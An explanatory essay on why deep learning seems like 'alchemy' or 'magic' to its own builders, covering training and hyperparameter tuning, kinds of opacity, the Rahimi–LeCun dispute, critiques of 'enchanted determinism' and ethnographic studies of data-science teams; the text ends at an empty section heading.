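# Why machine learning looks occult to its own practitioners, and why its results are hard to predict

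## How a model is built, and what is hidden from its builders

In machine learning, a program derives a rule from examples instead of being given one by a programmer. Speech recognition, spam filters, machine translation and chatbots all depend on it. Most current systems are neural networks, which are long mathematical formulas with adjustable numbers, from a few hundred in a classroom exercise to many billions in a large chatbot. Engineers choose the shape of the formula and a procedure, which then sets the numbers. "Deep learning" is machine learning that uses networks with many layers.

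People who build machine learning systems often describe their work in terms that sound unscientific. *Enchanted Determinism* (Campolo and Crawford, 2020) collects remarks in which prominent researchers speak of "magic", "alchemy" and a "black art". The complaint behind these words is that builders can get a model to work without knowing why it works, and often cannot predict whether the next one will. Some of this may come from the technology itself, some from the way teams organise their work, and some from habits of speech. Telling these causes apart requires a fairly exact picture of what a builder does.

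### One project, from data to test

Suppose a delivery firm wants to predict how many minutes each delivery will take. In ordinary programming, a programmer would write out the rule: five minutes for loading, four for each kilometre, and ten more if it rains. Every prediction follows from lines a person wrote, so if the predictions are wrong in wet weather, the programmer can find the line about rain and change it. *Public Constitutional AI* (2024) describes machine learning as replacing such predefined rules with patterns that the computer extracts from data. The programmer still writes code, but that code fits a formula to past deliveries and doesn't have to mention rain.

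The firm has records of 100,000 deliveries. Each record pairs inputs (distance, hour, weather, driver) with a label, the number of minutes the delivery took. Practitioners call training on such records supervised learning because the labels provide the right answers. The team splits the records into a training set of 80,000 for adjusting the model, a validation set of 10,000 for comparing versions of the model, and a test set of 10,000 that stays unused until the end.

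Next the team chooses an architecture, the layout of the network. A network consists of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the products, applies a fixed function to the sum and passes on the result. Training sets the weights automatically. An architecture on its own defines a family of possible formulas with the same structure and different weights, as Stein and Raidl (2026) point out in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, and training picks one of them.

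People have to choose everything else that defines the network and its training. These choices, called hyperparameters, include the number of layers, the method for drawing the starting weights, and the batch size (how many examples go into each adjustment). A configuration is a complete set of values for them. The starting weights and the order of the data are normally random, but a single number, the random seed, fixes both so that the team can in principle repeat them.

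Training needs a measure of error, which practitioners call the loss. A common one is the square of the difference between the prediction and the truth. The usual method for reducing the loss, gradient descent, is easiest to follow in a network with only one weight. Let the predicted time be the weight multiplied by the distance, and let the weight start at 3. The first record is a delivery of 2 kilometres that took 10 minutes. The model predicts 3 × 2 = 6 minutes, which is 4 too few, so the loss is 4² = 16.

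The gradient is the slope of the loss: how fast the loss changes as the weight changes. For this loss it equals −2 × distance × error, or −2 × 2 × 4 = −16. The minus sign means that a larger weight would lower the loss. The update rule is

new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient.

The learning rate is a hyperparameter that controls the size of the step. At 0.05, the new weight is 3 − 0.05 × (−16) = 3.8. The prediction rises to 7.6 minutes and the loss falls from 16 to 5.76. Other learning rates, applied to the same weight and the same delivery, give quite different results:

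| Learning rate | New weight | New prediction (minutes) | New loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3.8 | 7.6 | 5.76 |
| 0.125 | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 7 | 14 | 16 |
| 0.3 | 7.8 | 15.6 | 31.36 |

At a learning rate of 0.125, a single step lands on the right answer. At 0.25, the step overshoots by exactly the previous error, and on this one record the weight would jump between 3 and 7 forever. At 0.3, every step increases the error. School algebra gives the best learning rate for one weight and one delivery, but engineers have no comparable formula for a network with millions of weights. In such a network, the slope for each weight depends on the current values of all the others, so correcting one weight changes the corrections the others need. Stein and Raidl count this feedback among the reasons training is hard to understand.

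One complete execution of the procedure, through many thousands of such updates, is a training run. In a healthy run, as Quanta Magazine (2024) explains, the loss falls on the training data and also on data that the training did not use. If it falls on the training set and climbs on the validation set, the network has fitted the peculiarities of 80,000 old deliveries and will do badly on new ones. The team then changes something, perhaps the learning rate or the number of layers, and trains again. After enough rounds it takes the version with the lowest validation loss and tries it once on the test set. The single use matters. A team that picked the best of fifty versions by their test scores would be picking partly for luck, and the score would flatter the winner. (Whole fields share fixed tasks with a scoring rule, called benchmarks, in order to compare models from different teams, and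 the same danger applies to them.)

Developers build, test and change a model in this way until the results are good enough or the money runs out. The measure can be a person's judgment instead of a loss. *What Should an Anthropology of Algorithms Do?* describes an engineer on a music-recommendation team who changed how much popularity or tempo counted, listened to the resulting radio station, and adjusted the settings again. If he liked it, he passed it to a teammate, then to the whole team, the company and small groups of users. At each stage someone could decide that it sounded wrong.

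### Why nobody can try every setting

A team cannot try every configuration and keep the best, because there are too many. A modest network might plausibly have 15 hyperparameters. If each can take only 5 values, there are 5^15, or about 30.5 billion, configurations. At one minute a run, trying them all would take about 58,000 years. A thousand machines working in parallel would cut that to 58 years, but a sixteenth hyperparameter would raise it to 290. Many runs also take much longer than a minute, often hours or days. This estimate assumes one random seed per configuration, although a configuration can do well or badly by chance.

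Builders depend on judgement about where to look because hyperparameters interact, and the space of combinations is too large to map. The best learning rate, for example, often shifts when the batch size changes, so a value that worked best before may be a poor one after another setting changes. If every hyperparameter acted independently, there would be just as many combinations, but the team could tune them one at a time in 15 × 5 = 75 runs and finish in an hour and a quarter.

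Programs can do part of the search. Grid search, the simplest method, tries every combination of a few values for a few hyperparameters. Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to choose the next configuration. Evolutionary algorithms keep the better configurations and vary them. Franke, Lindauer and colleagues note that Bayesian and evolutionary methods find good configurations in fewer runs, but that practitioners still often use grid search. So at least some of the trial and error comes from the choice of method rather than the nature of networks. Even with the better programs, a person has to decide which hyperparameters to search and over what range.

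The builder has little theory to guide those decisions. Stein and Raidl find very few principled guidelines for choosing the starting weights, and observe that modellers often have to guess a setting and then refine it by trial and error. Practitioners at Google drew their *deep learning tuning playbook* from their own struggles with hyperparameters. They offer it as opinion rather than objective truth, and describe deep learning as "still in its infancy as an engineering discipline".

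### Secrets, predictions, learning and process

People usually call a system a "black box" when they cannot see how it works, but the term lumps together several kinds of ignorance with different causes and remedies.

Company secrecy is the easiest to set apart, because it hides nothing from the builders. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) takes its example from Frank Pasquale's work on financial and search algorithms, which outsiders cannot examine because the operators choose to conceal them, whatever their complexity. An engineer inside the firm can open the file, and a court can order the firm to show it to others. Such secrecy may add to the public's sense of mystery, but it cannot explain why the engineers themselves are puzzled.

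Prediction opacity means not knowing why a trained model gives the outputs it does. *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* illustrates it with physicists at the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, who were considering deep learning to sort particle collisions and discard the uninteresting ones. The new algorithms were faster than the old, but nobody could reconstruct why they kept one collision and discarded another. The physicists in such a case have all the data and could print out every weight. Similarly, if the delivery firm's network predicts 47 minutes for a trip that normally takes 20, its engineers can retrace each multiplication and still have no explanation that would make sense to a dispatcher.

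Models are hard to understand partly because of their size. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) distinguishes systems that a competent person could understand in principle, but that have too many connections to work through in practice, from systems that are opaque even in principle. It argues that machine learning will often produce the second kind too, because a system forms its own model of the patterns in the data. In an example from Campolo and Crawford, a network may recognise faces accurately without using eyes, noses or mouths, relying instead on correlations among pixels that people have no names for, and studying the weights for longer would not supply those names.

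Stein and Raidl use the term "learning opacity" for a lack of understanding of how the weights change during training and of the phenomena that appear along the way. One of their examples is grokking, in which a network fits its training data early on, does badly on new data for a long time, and then becomes good at the new data if training continues. Standard ideas about optimisation gave no reason to expect this. Quanta Magazine reports that Neel Nanda helped to show what calculation such networks perform on modular arithmetic (sums that wrap round, like hours on a clock) once they have grokked it. This is progress on prediction opacity, but an account of the finished calculation does not by itself explain why the network learned it so late.

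Learning opacity is odd because it persists even when a researcher has complete access. Stein and Raidl say that a researcher with the learning algorithm, hyperparameters, data and source code has a complete representation of the process. They attribute the remaining ignorance to the complexity of training.

Process opacity is a team's inability to say which of its own choices led to a result, and why. The blog post *deep learning the why question* (2018) gives the example of a published network whose designers applied batch normalisation, which rescales the numbers passing between layers, only in the middle two layers. They used max-pooling, which keeps the largest value from each small patch of an image, in the first two layers but not in the next three. The blogger contends that in the vast majority of cases, the only explanation for such choices is that the designers tried a number of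 versions and these worked best. "Vast majority" is the impression of a hostile critic, who brings up charlatanry, but the situation he describes follows naturally from repeated building and testing. A team that changes three settings between runs and sees the loss drop does not know which change was responsible.

Process opacity can also be partly cured with more training runs. The team can undo one change at a time and train again, which takes three more runs for three changes. If the changes work only in combination, it has to try all eight combinations, and for ten changes there are 1,024. Teams with deadlines seldom do this, so their ignorance is due more to how the work is organised than to the technology. Records and extra runs can show only which choice mattered. To explain why it mattered, the team would need to understand how training works, and there it meets learning opacity.

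### "Occult" in two senses

Campolo and Crawford collected the words that practitioners are on record as using. "Occult" is an older word, from the Latin for "hidden", and its old scientific use had no necessary connection with spirits. Newton, in *Opticks*, wrote of gravity and similar principles that "these are manifest Qualities, and their Causes only are occult." Anyone could watch a stone fall, but for Newton the cause was still to be discovered. A trained network fits the description well, because anyone can measure its test loss but the reason for that loss is obscure.

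Newton distinguished his use of "occult" from that of the Aristotelians, who in his account explained a thing's behaviour by a hidden quality that nobody could ever uncover. He objected that this explains nothing and stops further inquiry. People in machine learning use "magic" in both ways. The word is harmless, and may be accurate, when they use it to admit that the cause is still unknown, but it is empty as an explanation.

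The comparison with gravity also has a limit. Newton could not say what gravity was, but his law let him calculate where a planet would be. A science can therefore predict effects whose causes are hidden. Builders of networks frequently complain that the causes are hidden and that they can't predict the effects.

"Occult" also suggests knowledge that passes from master to apprentice and that books do not contain. Economists and philosophers call a skill tacit knowledge when a person can use it but cannot fully put it into words. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2025) quotes a description of such an art: "It can be passed on only by example from master to apprentice". Even applying written instructions to a real case usually takes tacit knowledge. Novices will accept long hours and low pay to work beside the best practitioners.

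Gradient Flow's *Deep Learning oral traditions* reports that Ilya Sutskever, later a co-founder of OpenAI, spoke of a strong "oral tradition" in training neural networks. Practitioners shared tricks for choosing settings that were hard to learn from published papers, and the best way to pick them up was to work with someone experienced. A newcomer without a mentor could still work out rules of thumb through a lot of trial and error.

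This can happen without anyone keeping a secret. In the passage on apprenticeship, the apprentice picks up even rules that the master does not know he is following. If so, the master cannot tell which of these habits improve the model and which merely happened to be in place on the day a run went well, so he passes on both.

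## What practitioners say about their own work

People have compared artificial intelligence to alchemy and magic for about sixty years, but their complaint has changed. The earliest well-known comparison came from outside the field and was about a different technology.

### Dreyfus and the first alchemists

In the early 1960s the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, recruited the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus to evaluate its new artificial intelligence programme, led by Allen Newell and Herbert Simon (Brey, 2001). *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (Dreyfus, 1965) described a recurring pattern of dramatic early success followed by sudden difficulties. Simon predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but in October 1960 the chess program he wrote with Newell and J. C. Shaw lost to a ten-year-old novice in 35 moves. Dreyfus considered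 machine translation, on which five government agencies had spent about 16 million dollars, the field's clearest failure.

Campolo and Crawford quote the passage that gave Dreyfus's paper its title. Dreyfus wrote that alchemy had shown that once a line of research has begun well, it "can always be justified and continued by those who prefer adventure to patience". He was accusing the field of overconfidence. Most of the programs he attacked followed rules that people had written, so a programmer could trace why a chess program chose a bad move. Dreyfus had in mind the alchemists' failure to make gold, whereas practitioners who use the word today mean that they get results without knowing how.

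The paper drew angry replies. Seymour Papert, in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, accused Dreyfus of believing that no algorithm could do something because he himself could not imagine how one would. The outcome in chess was eventually embarrassing for both sides, because a computer did beat the world champion, but not until 1997, thirty years after Simon's deadline.

### A black art that could be taught

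In *A Few Useful Things to Know about Machine Learning*, a 2012 article for practitioners, Pedro Domingos wrote that successful applications require a substantial amount of "black art" that is hard to find in textbooks. Without this folk knowledge, he said, projects took longer than necessary or turned out worse. The phrase "black art" has often been repeated, usually without his remark a few lines later that much of the folk knowledge is "fairly easy to communicate". The article then sets out twelve lessons.

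A result can seem uncanny and still have a plain explanation. Intuitions formed in three dimensions fail when each example has hundreds of features. Domingos remarks that most of the volume of a high-dimensional orange is in the skin. In d dimensions, volume grows with the radius to the power d, so if the skin takes up the outer 5 per cent of the radius, the pulp fills 0.95^d of the whole. That is 86 per cent in three dimensions and 0.6 per cent in a hundred. A beginner who pictures data as a cloud with a dense middle will therefore make bad choices without seeing why, and a page of explanation can help.

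Domingos drew many of his examples from older methods such as decision trees, which sort cases by a series of simple tests. A person can often read a small tree from top to bottom. Builders spoke of a black art even when the finished model was readable, which suggests that part of the problem was how they passed on their skills. Domingos also wrote, "Machine learning is not magic; it can't get something from nothing."

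In a 2016 essay, the machine learning researcher Alex Irpan compared research to a casino in which a person's job, funding or degree depends on a slot machine. In his words, "you get lucky, or try so many times you have to get lucky." He wrote that standard practice was to publish a few good settings and none of those that failed, and that sometimes even the published settings did not work.

Domingos uses an example to show how this affects the evidence. Suppose 1,000 investment funds each have an even chance of beating the market in any year. One fund's chance of winning ten years running is 1 in 1,024, but the chance that at least one fund does so is about 62 per cent. People who read only about the winner will credit its manager with skill. Readers of papers that leave out the failed settings are in much the same position.

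Irpan did not think it was all luck, though. He wrote that people who train enough models develop an intuition for which settings matter and can diagnose common failures, but never understand training well enough to guarantee success. Experiments on skill can test whether that intuition is as good as it feels.

### The alchemy dispute

The best-known statement comes from a speech Ali Rahimi of Google gave in December 2017 at NIPS, a leading machine learning conference. He was accepting a test-of-time award for a paper he wrote with Ben Recht of Berkeley. Synced's *LeCun vs Rahimi* (2017) quotes the speech's central claim: "Machine learning has become alchemy."

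Rahimi meant this partly as praise. Live Science's *Google AI Expert* quotes his reminder that alchemy worked, in that alchemists invented metallurgy, dyeing techniques and glass-making processes. They also believed they could turn base metals into gold and that leeches cured disease. He worried about what people now built with such methods. "If you're building photo-sharing services, alchemy is fine", he wrote, but systems that govern health care and civil debate ought to rest on verifiable knowledge.

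The speech relied on examples of training that went wrong for no visible reason. Rahimi and Recht (2017), in *An Addendum to Alchemy*, published days later, went back over them and conceded one. A practitioner named Boris had seen training break after a change in how the software rounded numbers. He was using Adam, a variant of gradient descent that adjusts the step for each weight according to the recent size of its gradients. Adam keeps a running average of squared gradients:

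new average = β₂ × old average + (1 − β₂) × gradient².

β₂ is a hyperparameter, normally 0.999, so each new gradient contributes a thousandth of its square. Because the average starts at zero, it is too small at first, and after t steps Adam compensates by dividing it by 1 − β₂^t. The new rounding turned 0.999 into 1. New gradients then contributed nothing, and the correction became a division by 1 − 1 = 0. A colleague found the cause, and Rahimi and Recht agreed that it was a software bug and no mystery of the algorithm.

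They stood by two other cases, in which changing the order of additions led gradient descent to very different solutions. The order of a sum makes no difference in exact arithmetic, but computers round as they go, and training repeats such sums an enormous number of times. With three significant digits, for example, 100 + 0.4 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101.

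Rahimi and Recht also defended an example in which gradient descent failed to converge when training a very small network. A colleague had objected that the problem was abnormally hard because its condition number, a measure of how unevenly a matrix stretches different directions, was 10^20. Rahimi and Recht reduced the number to 10^5 and reported that gradient descent behaved similarly.

Rahimi and Recht argue that practitioners adjust an architecture until gradient descent, or a relative such as Adam, can fit it. The designs that survive suit that training method, and an optimiser that reduces the training error faster can give worse results on new data. If they are right, a team can't improve the network and its training method separately, because a better version of one may make the whole system worse.

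In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, Yann LeCun, then at Facebook, called the speech insulting and, more importantly, wrong. He argued that inventions have almost always come before the theory that explains them, as the telescope did before optics, the steam engine before thermodynamics and the aeroplane before aerodynamics. He compared complaining that deep learning lacks a theory to criticising James Watt for not being Carnot. He also said that theorists prefer simple phenomena and take up a complicated one only once it has practical importance.

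He also gave an example from the field's past. The loss of a neural network is non-convex, which roughly means that it can have many valleys, so nobody could prove that training would find the lowest one. According to LeCun, researchers abandoned neural networks for more than ten years because they lacked such guarantees, despite ample evidence that the networks worked. They had turned to methods they could prove things about, like someone who looks for lost car keys under a street light because the light is better there. His account leaves out other possible reasons for the neglect, such as slow computers and small datasets, but it describes a real harm of demanding theory too early.

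*Alchemy, Rigour and Engineering* (2017), written within days of Rahimi's speech, suggests that LeCun argued against points Rahimi had not made. Rahimi and Recht said in their addendum that the most important part of rigour, for them, was better experiments rather than more mathematics. They wanted researchers to run controlled tests as a physicist would, and to treat "because it worked" as a justification of last resort. LeCun's examples show that useful machines can precede theory, which neither side disputed, but they don't show that trial and error without controlled experiments is good enough.

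### What Watt knew

LeCun's example of the steam engine supports his claim that the engine came before the theory. Thomas Newcomen had an engine pumping water from a mine in 1712. Sadi Carnot did not publish the work that founded thermodynamics until 1824.

Watt's work is an awkward example for him. In the 1760s, while repairing a model of Newcomen's engine at the University of Glasgow, Watt noticed that it used far too much steam. He measured the steam used in each stroke and found it was several times the volume of the cylinder. The engine sprayed cold water into the cylinder to condense the steam, so the next charge of steam had to reheat the metal. Watt solved this by condensing the steam in a separate vessel and keeping the cylinder hot. He had no theory of heat engines, but he knew which part wasted the steam and why. His contemporary John Smeaton ran a small test engine and changed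 one thing at a time. Rahimi and Recht were asking for this kind of work.

Theory later added the power to say in advance what an engine could do. In its modern form, Carnot's result limits the fraction of heat that any engine can turn into work to

1 − (temperature of the cold side ÷ temperature of the hot side),

with both temperatures measured from absolute zero. Steam at 100 °C (373 K) and a condenser at 40 °C (313 K) allow at most 16 per cent. Steam at 180 °C (453 K) allows 31 per cent. Engineers were already using hotter, high-pressure steam before Carnot wrote, which is another point for LeCun. But no amount of building could have told them where the ceiling was, and thermodynamics also explained why perpetual motion machines, on which inventors had spent centuries, would never work. LeCun's list contains only inventions that succeeded. Someone who lacks the theory can't tell beforehand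 whether he is working on a steam engine or on perpetual motion.

Windows on Theory's *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018) compares cryptography before Claude Shannon's mathematical work and the invention of public-key methods to alchemy. People had used ciphers for centuries, and some were considered unbreakable until somebody broke them. A cipher may have worked so far only because no capable opponent has tried to break it. A network that does well on a benchmark may also fail when conditions change, but a team can measure its errors on new data, while the owner of a broken cipher may never find out that it was broken.

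### Winning and knowing

Rahimi followed the speech with a paper, "Winner's Curse?" (2018), written with D. Sculley and other colleagues at Google. According to Quartz's *Google's engineers say that "magic spells" are ruining AI research*, the paper argues that the field rewards "wins", or beating the previous best score on a benchmark, more than it rewards knowledge. The title borrows a term from auctions, where the highest bidder is likely to be the one who most overestimated the prize's value.

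A new method can beat an older one just because its inventors tried it more times. Suppose two methods are equally good, and each try produces a normally distributed score with the same average and a standard deviation of one point. A team tries its own method 50 times and the older one 5 times, then reports the best score of each. On average, the best of 50 will be about 2.25 points above the mean and the best of 5 about 1.16, so the new method will appear to win by about 1.1 points.

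Sculley, Rahimi and their colleagues proposed several remedies, including ablation studies, which remove the parts of a system one at a time to see what each contributes. Bownds (2018) reproduces part of a report in *Science* that connects this advice with a translation system. According to Quartz, the system worked better once researchers had removed some of its additions. Its creators evidently had not known which parts improved its performance, a clear case of process opacity.

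Sliced analysis breaks an average score down by type of case. A new version of the delivery firm's model could cut the average error from 8 minutes to 7 while making predictions for wet days worse. This would happen if nine in ten deliveries took place in dry weather and their error fell from 8 minutes to 6.5, while the error on wet days rose from 8 to 11.5. The team would not see this from the average alone. The paper also recommended sanity checks, which try a system on altered or counterfactual data.

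None of these remedies needs a new theory, but researchers still had to be told about them, partly because of how the field is organised. In a comment to *Science* that Quartz repeats, Csaba Szepesvári of DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, said that a paper is more likely to be published if its algorithm beats a benchmark than if it sheds light on how the software works.

In the same *Science* report, François Chollet, also at Google, said that people "gravitate around cargo-cult practices" and rely on "folklore and magic spells". People who follow a cargo-cult practice copy the outward form of something that once worked and hope for the same result. In the passage Bownds reproduces, Chollet's example was the learning rate, which people tune with pet methods without understanding why one is better than another. He was criticising the habits of colleagues, some of whom could presumably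 have compared the methods themselves.

In the same article, Rahimi went further, saying "Many of us feel like we're operating on alien technology" and calling the entire field a black box. According to Live Science, he meant that researchers understand neither how a model makes its predictions nor the techniques they use to build it.

### Magic, benevolence and models that grow

Some practitioners describe a lack of understanding that better habits would not fix. Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard textbook on artificial intelligence, told an interviewer in a 2018 book that deep learning was "still a kind of magic, because it really didn't have to happen that way." Campolo and Crawford quote the passage at length. Russell said that some property of images and speech makes it relatively easy for a deep network to learn a good predictor from them, and that why this happens was still "anyone's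 guess". He added that theorists were beginning to understand it.

Domingos had set out the logical side of the same puzzle. A rule that gives a yes-or-no answer from 100 yes-or-no facts has 2^100 possible inputs, about 10^30, so a million examples leave almost all of them unseen. With no further assumptions, no method can beat random guessing on the rest. Domingos argued that learning succeeds because the rules people care about are far from random. For example, similar cases tend to have similar answers. This explains why learning is possible in general, but not why deep networks in particular do so well with photographs.

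In 2020 Noam Shazeer of Google, one of the inventors of the transformer architecture behind most chatbots, made the most quoted joke on the subject. "GLU Variants Improve Transformer" tests replacements for one component of each layer, in which one computed quantity multiplies another. Some of them improved the results, but Shazeer offered no explanation, writing, "we attribute their success, as all else, to divine benevolence." He had carefully kept the number of weights about the same across versions, and he could tell which change had made the difference, but not why it helped. This is a nearly pure case of learning opacity. In Newton's terms, the effect was manifest and its cause was hidden. Other laboratories adopted one of the variants anyway, including Meta for its Llama models.

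In April 2025 Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay called "The Urgency of Interpretability". He wrote that people outside the field are often surprised and alarmed to learn that developers do not understand how their own systems work, and that this lack of understanding is "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology". He repeated his co-founder Chris Olah's saying that such systems are grown more than they are built. His main concern was that nobody can say precisely why a model produces a particular output, such as why it chooses one word over another when it summarises a document. The historical claim is doubtful, because physicians used aspirin for some seventy years before anyone worked out how it relieved pain. The admission is easier to believe, since a company gains little from telling customers that it doesn't understand its product. Anthropic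 does have some interest in making it, though, because it also does the research that Amodei was urging others to take up.

### Does the mystery protect the makers?

Campolo and Crawford think such language does harm. They start from the sociologist Max Weber, who held that modern people live in a disenchanted world, one without mysterious forces, where they could in principle master everything by calculation. Deep learning fits this picture badly because it consists entirely of calculation, yet its own experts call it magic. Campolo and Crawford call this way of talking "enchanted determinism". Experts and observers describe the systems as mysterious, while people also trust them as highly accurate, even superhuman, and use them to sort human beings. Campolo and Crawford argue that this combination puts the systems beyond criticism and shields their creators from responsibility for the consequences.

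Experts such as Russell, Rahimi and Chollet clearly do use the language of mystery. Campolo and Crawford treat their remarks, along with Domingos's phrase "black art", as one discourse, although the speakers were recommending different things. Rahimi and Chollet were critics who wanted the field to stop working this way, and Domingos was explaining how to teach the art.

The evidence for exaggerated trust comes largely from other people. After AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, beat the champion Lee Sedol, a reporter for *Wired* credited machines with "moments of genius". Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, described the play of a successor program as "chess from another dimension". Campolo and Crawford's most troubling case is a 2018 study by Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski of Stanford, which used photographs from a dating site to infer sexual orientation. Its model was right for 81 per cent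 of men and 71 per cent of women, compared with 61 and 54 per cent for human judges. Wang and Kosinski could not say exactly what the model had picked up, but they concluded that faces contain more information about orientation than the human brain can perceive or interpret. Their paper does combine high accuracy with a missing explanation, and its argument rests on the accuracy.

Other experts, by contrast, gave reason to trust the systems less. Campolo and Crawford describe how Ian Goodfellow and colleagues added a pattern too faint to see to a picture of a panda, which made a network label it a gibbon with high confidence. Goodfellow's group concluded that a model can do well on its test data without truly understanding the task.

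The claim about responsibility has the weakest support. Campolo and Crawford quote an excuse ("how could we have known?") but attribute it to nobody, and none of the makers they quote denies responsibility by calling the system a mystery. Wang and Kosinski defended their study as a warning about what governments and companies might already be doing. Rahimi and Amodei both cited the lack of understanding as a reason for builders to do more. Campolo and Crawford could reply that describing systems as mysterious can shield companies from blame whatever the speakers intend, even if nobody pleads ignorance. That may be true, but to establish it, somebody would have to examine court cases or complaints and see whether companies escape blame more often when people regard the system as inexplicable.

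### Magic as anthropologists know it

Larsson and Viktorelius (2022) write in *Reducing the contingency of the world* that scholars who discuss machine learning and magic rarely define magic. Some use the word for technology that works perfectly and without effort, others for an irrational belief in technology. Neither meaning has much to do with the practices anthropologists have studied. Larsson and Viktorelius treat magic as a method of reaching a practical goal, such as health, wealth or knowledge, by an action whose supposed effect is incompatible with present science. An oracle is magic used to gain knowledge.

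One project used machine learning to save fuel on cargo ships. The system used past records of ships and weather to predict how a ship would behave, so that the crew could choose how much power to use. One developer called the product a "crystal ball" and, when describing it to customers, "automagic". A data science manager disliked such talk because customers who saw the system as "hocus pocus" overestimated what it could do. The talk of magic was partly a sales pitch, made by someone who knew how much work went into the product.

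Larsson and Viktorelius point out that real magic is seldom effortless either. Powerful rituals take a lot of work, and so did preparing the shipping data. The team had to find out what each ship recorded, remove faulty values and scale the rest. Building the system took more effort than the fuel saved on a single voyage could justify. Magic and machine learning also both need a specialist to put the results into ordinary language. The priestess at Delphi spoke in riddles, and the ship's crew received statistical estimates that often contradicted their experience of the sea.

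The comparison is most useful for understanding how people explain failure. A diviner whose prediction fails can defend the method by saying that someone performed the ritual wrongly, misread the answer or used counter-magic. When the shipping system disappointed its users, the team sometimes blamed the model's design but often gave other reasons, such as the crew using the tool incorrectly. Weather outside the training data could also make the predictions wrong, and the team worried that outsiders might feed the system false signals. Any of these explanations may be true, but together they can be used to excuse every error.

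Larsson and Viktorelius think magic and machine learning are most alike in their purpose, since both help people cope with uncertainty. The anthropologist Bronisław Malinowski reported that Trobriand Islanders used their strongest magic for dangerous voyages in deep water. The developers likewise expected their system to be most useful in rough or changing weather, because holding a constant speed in calm seas takes constant power, which leaves little to predict.

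Some of the parallels prove little because they also fit things like tax law, which is costly and needs an interpreter. Larsson and Viktorelius themselves stress the main difference, which is that developers can evaluate a model's predictions systematically and find scientific explanations for many of its errors. The shipping company, for example, can compare the predicted arrival time with the actual one. Their comparison also fits the customers and crews who receive the predictions better than it fits a developer wondering why one configuration trained and another did not.

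### How far to believe the speakers

These statements are good evidence of how the work feels and of what experienced people will admit in public. Irpan's frustration is real whether or not research resembles a slot machine. An admission of ignorance also deserves some weight when it comes from someone with a reputation to protect, such as Russell or Shazeer, although speakers have an incentive to be striking in a prize speech and flattering in a sales meeting.

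Practitioners can still be wrong to find a result mysterious. Rahimi thought Boris's training failure strange enough to show to a conference, but it was caused by a number being rounded to 1. Someone who doesn't know why a run failed usually can't tell whether the cause is a bug a colleague could find in an afternoon or something nobody yet understands. Practitioners can also be wrongly confident, which is why Chollet worried about people with favourite learning rates. To find out who is right, somebody has to watch teams at work, test their predictions or repeat their runs.

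The quotations also don't show how common the feeling is. The word "magic" is weak evidence of it, because writers applied the word to computers long before deep learning. Larsson and Viktorelius cite a 1995 study in which 36 per cent of *Time* magazine's computer-related articles contained magical or religious language. The speakers are also few and mostly prominent, and Rahimi, Sculley, Chollet and Shazeer all worked for the same company. They are quoted because they said something memorable about a difficulty, and engineers whose models trained properly at the first attempt had little reason to write about it.

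## Studies inside development teams

Ethnographers spend months among the people they study and record what they do. In a development team, they can watch members make a choice, see the result and hear them explain it to each other. This shows what happens when a model behaves unexpectedly, which public statements don't. Ethnographers also observe routine work, which matters because a dull decision that nobody wrote down can make a model look mysterious.

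### What "30 per cent" meant

*Trust in Data Science* (Passi and Jackson, 2018) draws on the six months, from June to November 2017, that Samir Passi spent working as a data scientist at a large American e-commerce and media company, which Passi and Jackson call DeepNetwork. His team had eight to eleven members, including him, and built models for the many businesses the company owned. The research produced more than 50 interviews and 400 pages of notes. Passi and Jackson describe four recurring tensions in the team's work: what numbers mean, how far to trust intuition, which data to believe, and how much anyone can see inside a model.

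One of DeepNetwork's businesses, which sold online customer-management services, wanted to know which customers were about to cancel. Two data scientists each built a model. David used customers' subscriptions and settings, for which he had two years of monthly records. Max used what customers did on the platform, but he had no history because each day's records overwrote the previous day's. David's model scored about 20 per cent and Max's about 30. A business analyst who had hoped for 80 or 90 per cent said his expectations "were shattered".

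The team's score was the share of flagged customers who really did cancel, which is narrower than accuracy in the everyday sense. About 30 of every 100 customers flagged by Max's model cancelled. Whether that is good depends on how many customers cancel overall. If 5 in 100 do, a random list would score about 5 per cent, and Max's score would be six times as high.

People also wanted different things from the model. The chief technology officer of the business wanted above all to miss nobody. He said he would be delighted if the 2,700 or so customers his staff contacted each month included all 500 who might leave. The data scientists tried hardest to avoid flagging customers who were going to stay. An invented case shows how these aims conflict. Suppose the business has 10,000 customers, of whom 500 will leave:

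| Model | Customers flagged | Share of leavers caught | Share of flagged who leave | Share of stayers left alone | Share of all customers classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2,700, including 500 leavers | 100% | 18.5% | 76.8% | 78% |
| B | 1,000, including 300 leavers | 60% | 30% | 92.6% | 91% |
| C | none | 0% | no value | 100% | 95% |

Statisticians call the three middle measures recall, precision and specificity. The technology officer would pick A, and the data scientists would prefer B. A manager who asked only for the highest overall accuracy would get C, which never issues a warning. Someone who hears only one of these percentages learns little about the model unless the team also says which measure it is and why they chose it.

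The scores at DeepNetwork never rose, but the data scientists grew less disappointed with them. They began to stress how hard it is to predict why people cancel, and they replaced the labels "likely to churn" and "not likely to churn" with a list of customers ranked by risk. The head of data science told Passi that this took the emphasis off the 30 per cent. A ranked list is also more useful to staff who have time to call only the first 200 names.

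Passi and Jackson saw the same habit in other projects. The team analyzed and explained disappointing numbers, but often reported good ones without questioning them. Process opacity can easily arise this way, since a team that investigates only its failures will not learn why it succeeded.

The business analysts called the results useful within minutes of seeing them, because the features (the recorded facts about each customer) that the model weighted most heavily were things they already watched. One analyst asked why a feature he considered important was missing from the top ten. The project manager suggested that the business might already be handling it so well that it no longer distinguished the customers who left. He may have been right. If staff call every customer who complains, and those customers then stay, complaints will stop predicting cancellations. But this reasoning lets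 people count familiar features in the model's favor without counting missing ones against it, much as the developers of the shipping system could excuse any bad forecast. The analysts did at least agree to a pilot test, which the model could fail.

### Choices that leave no trace

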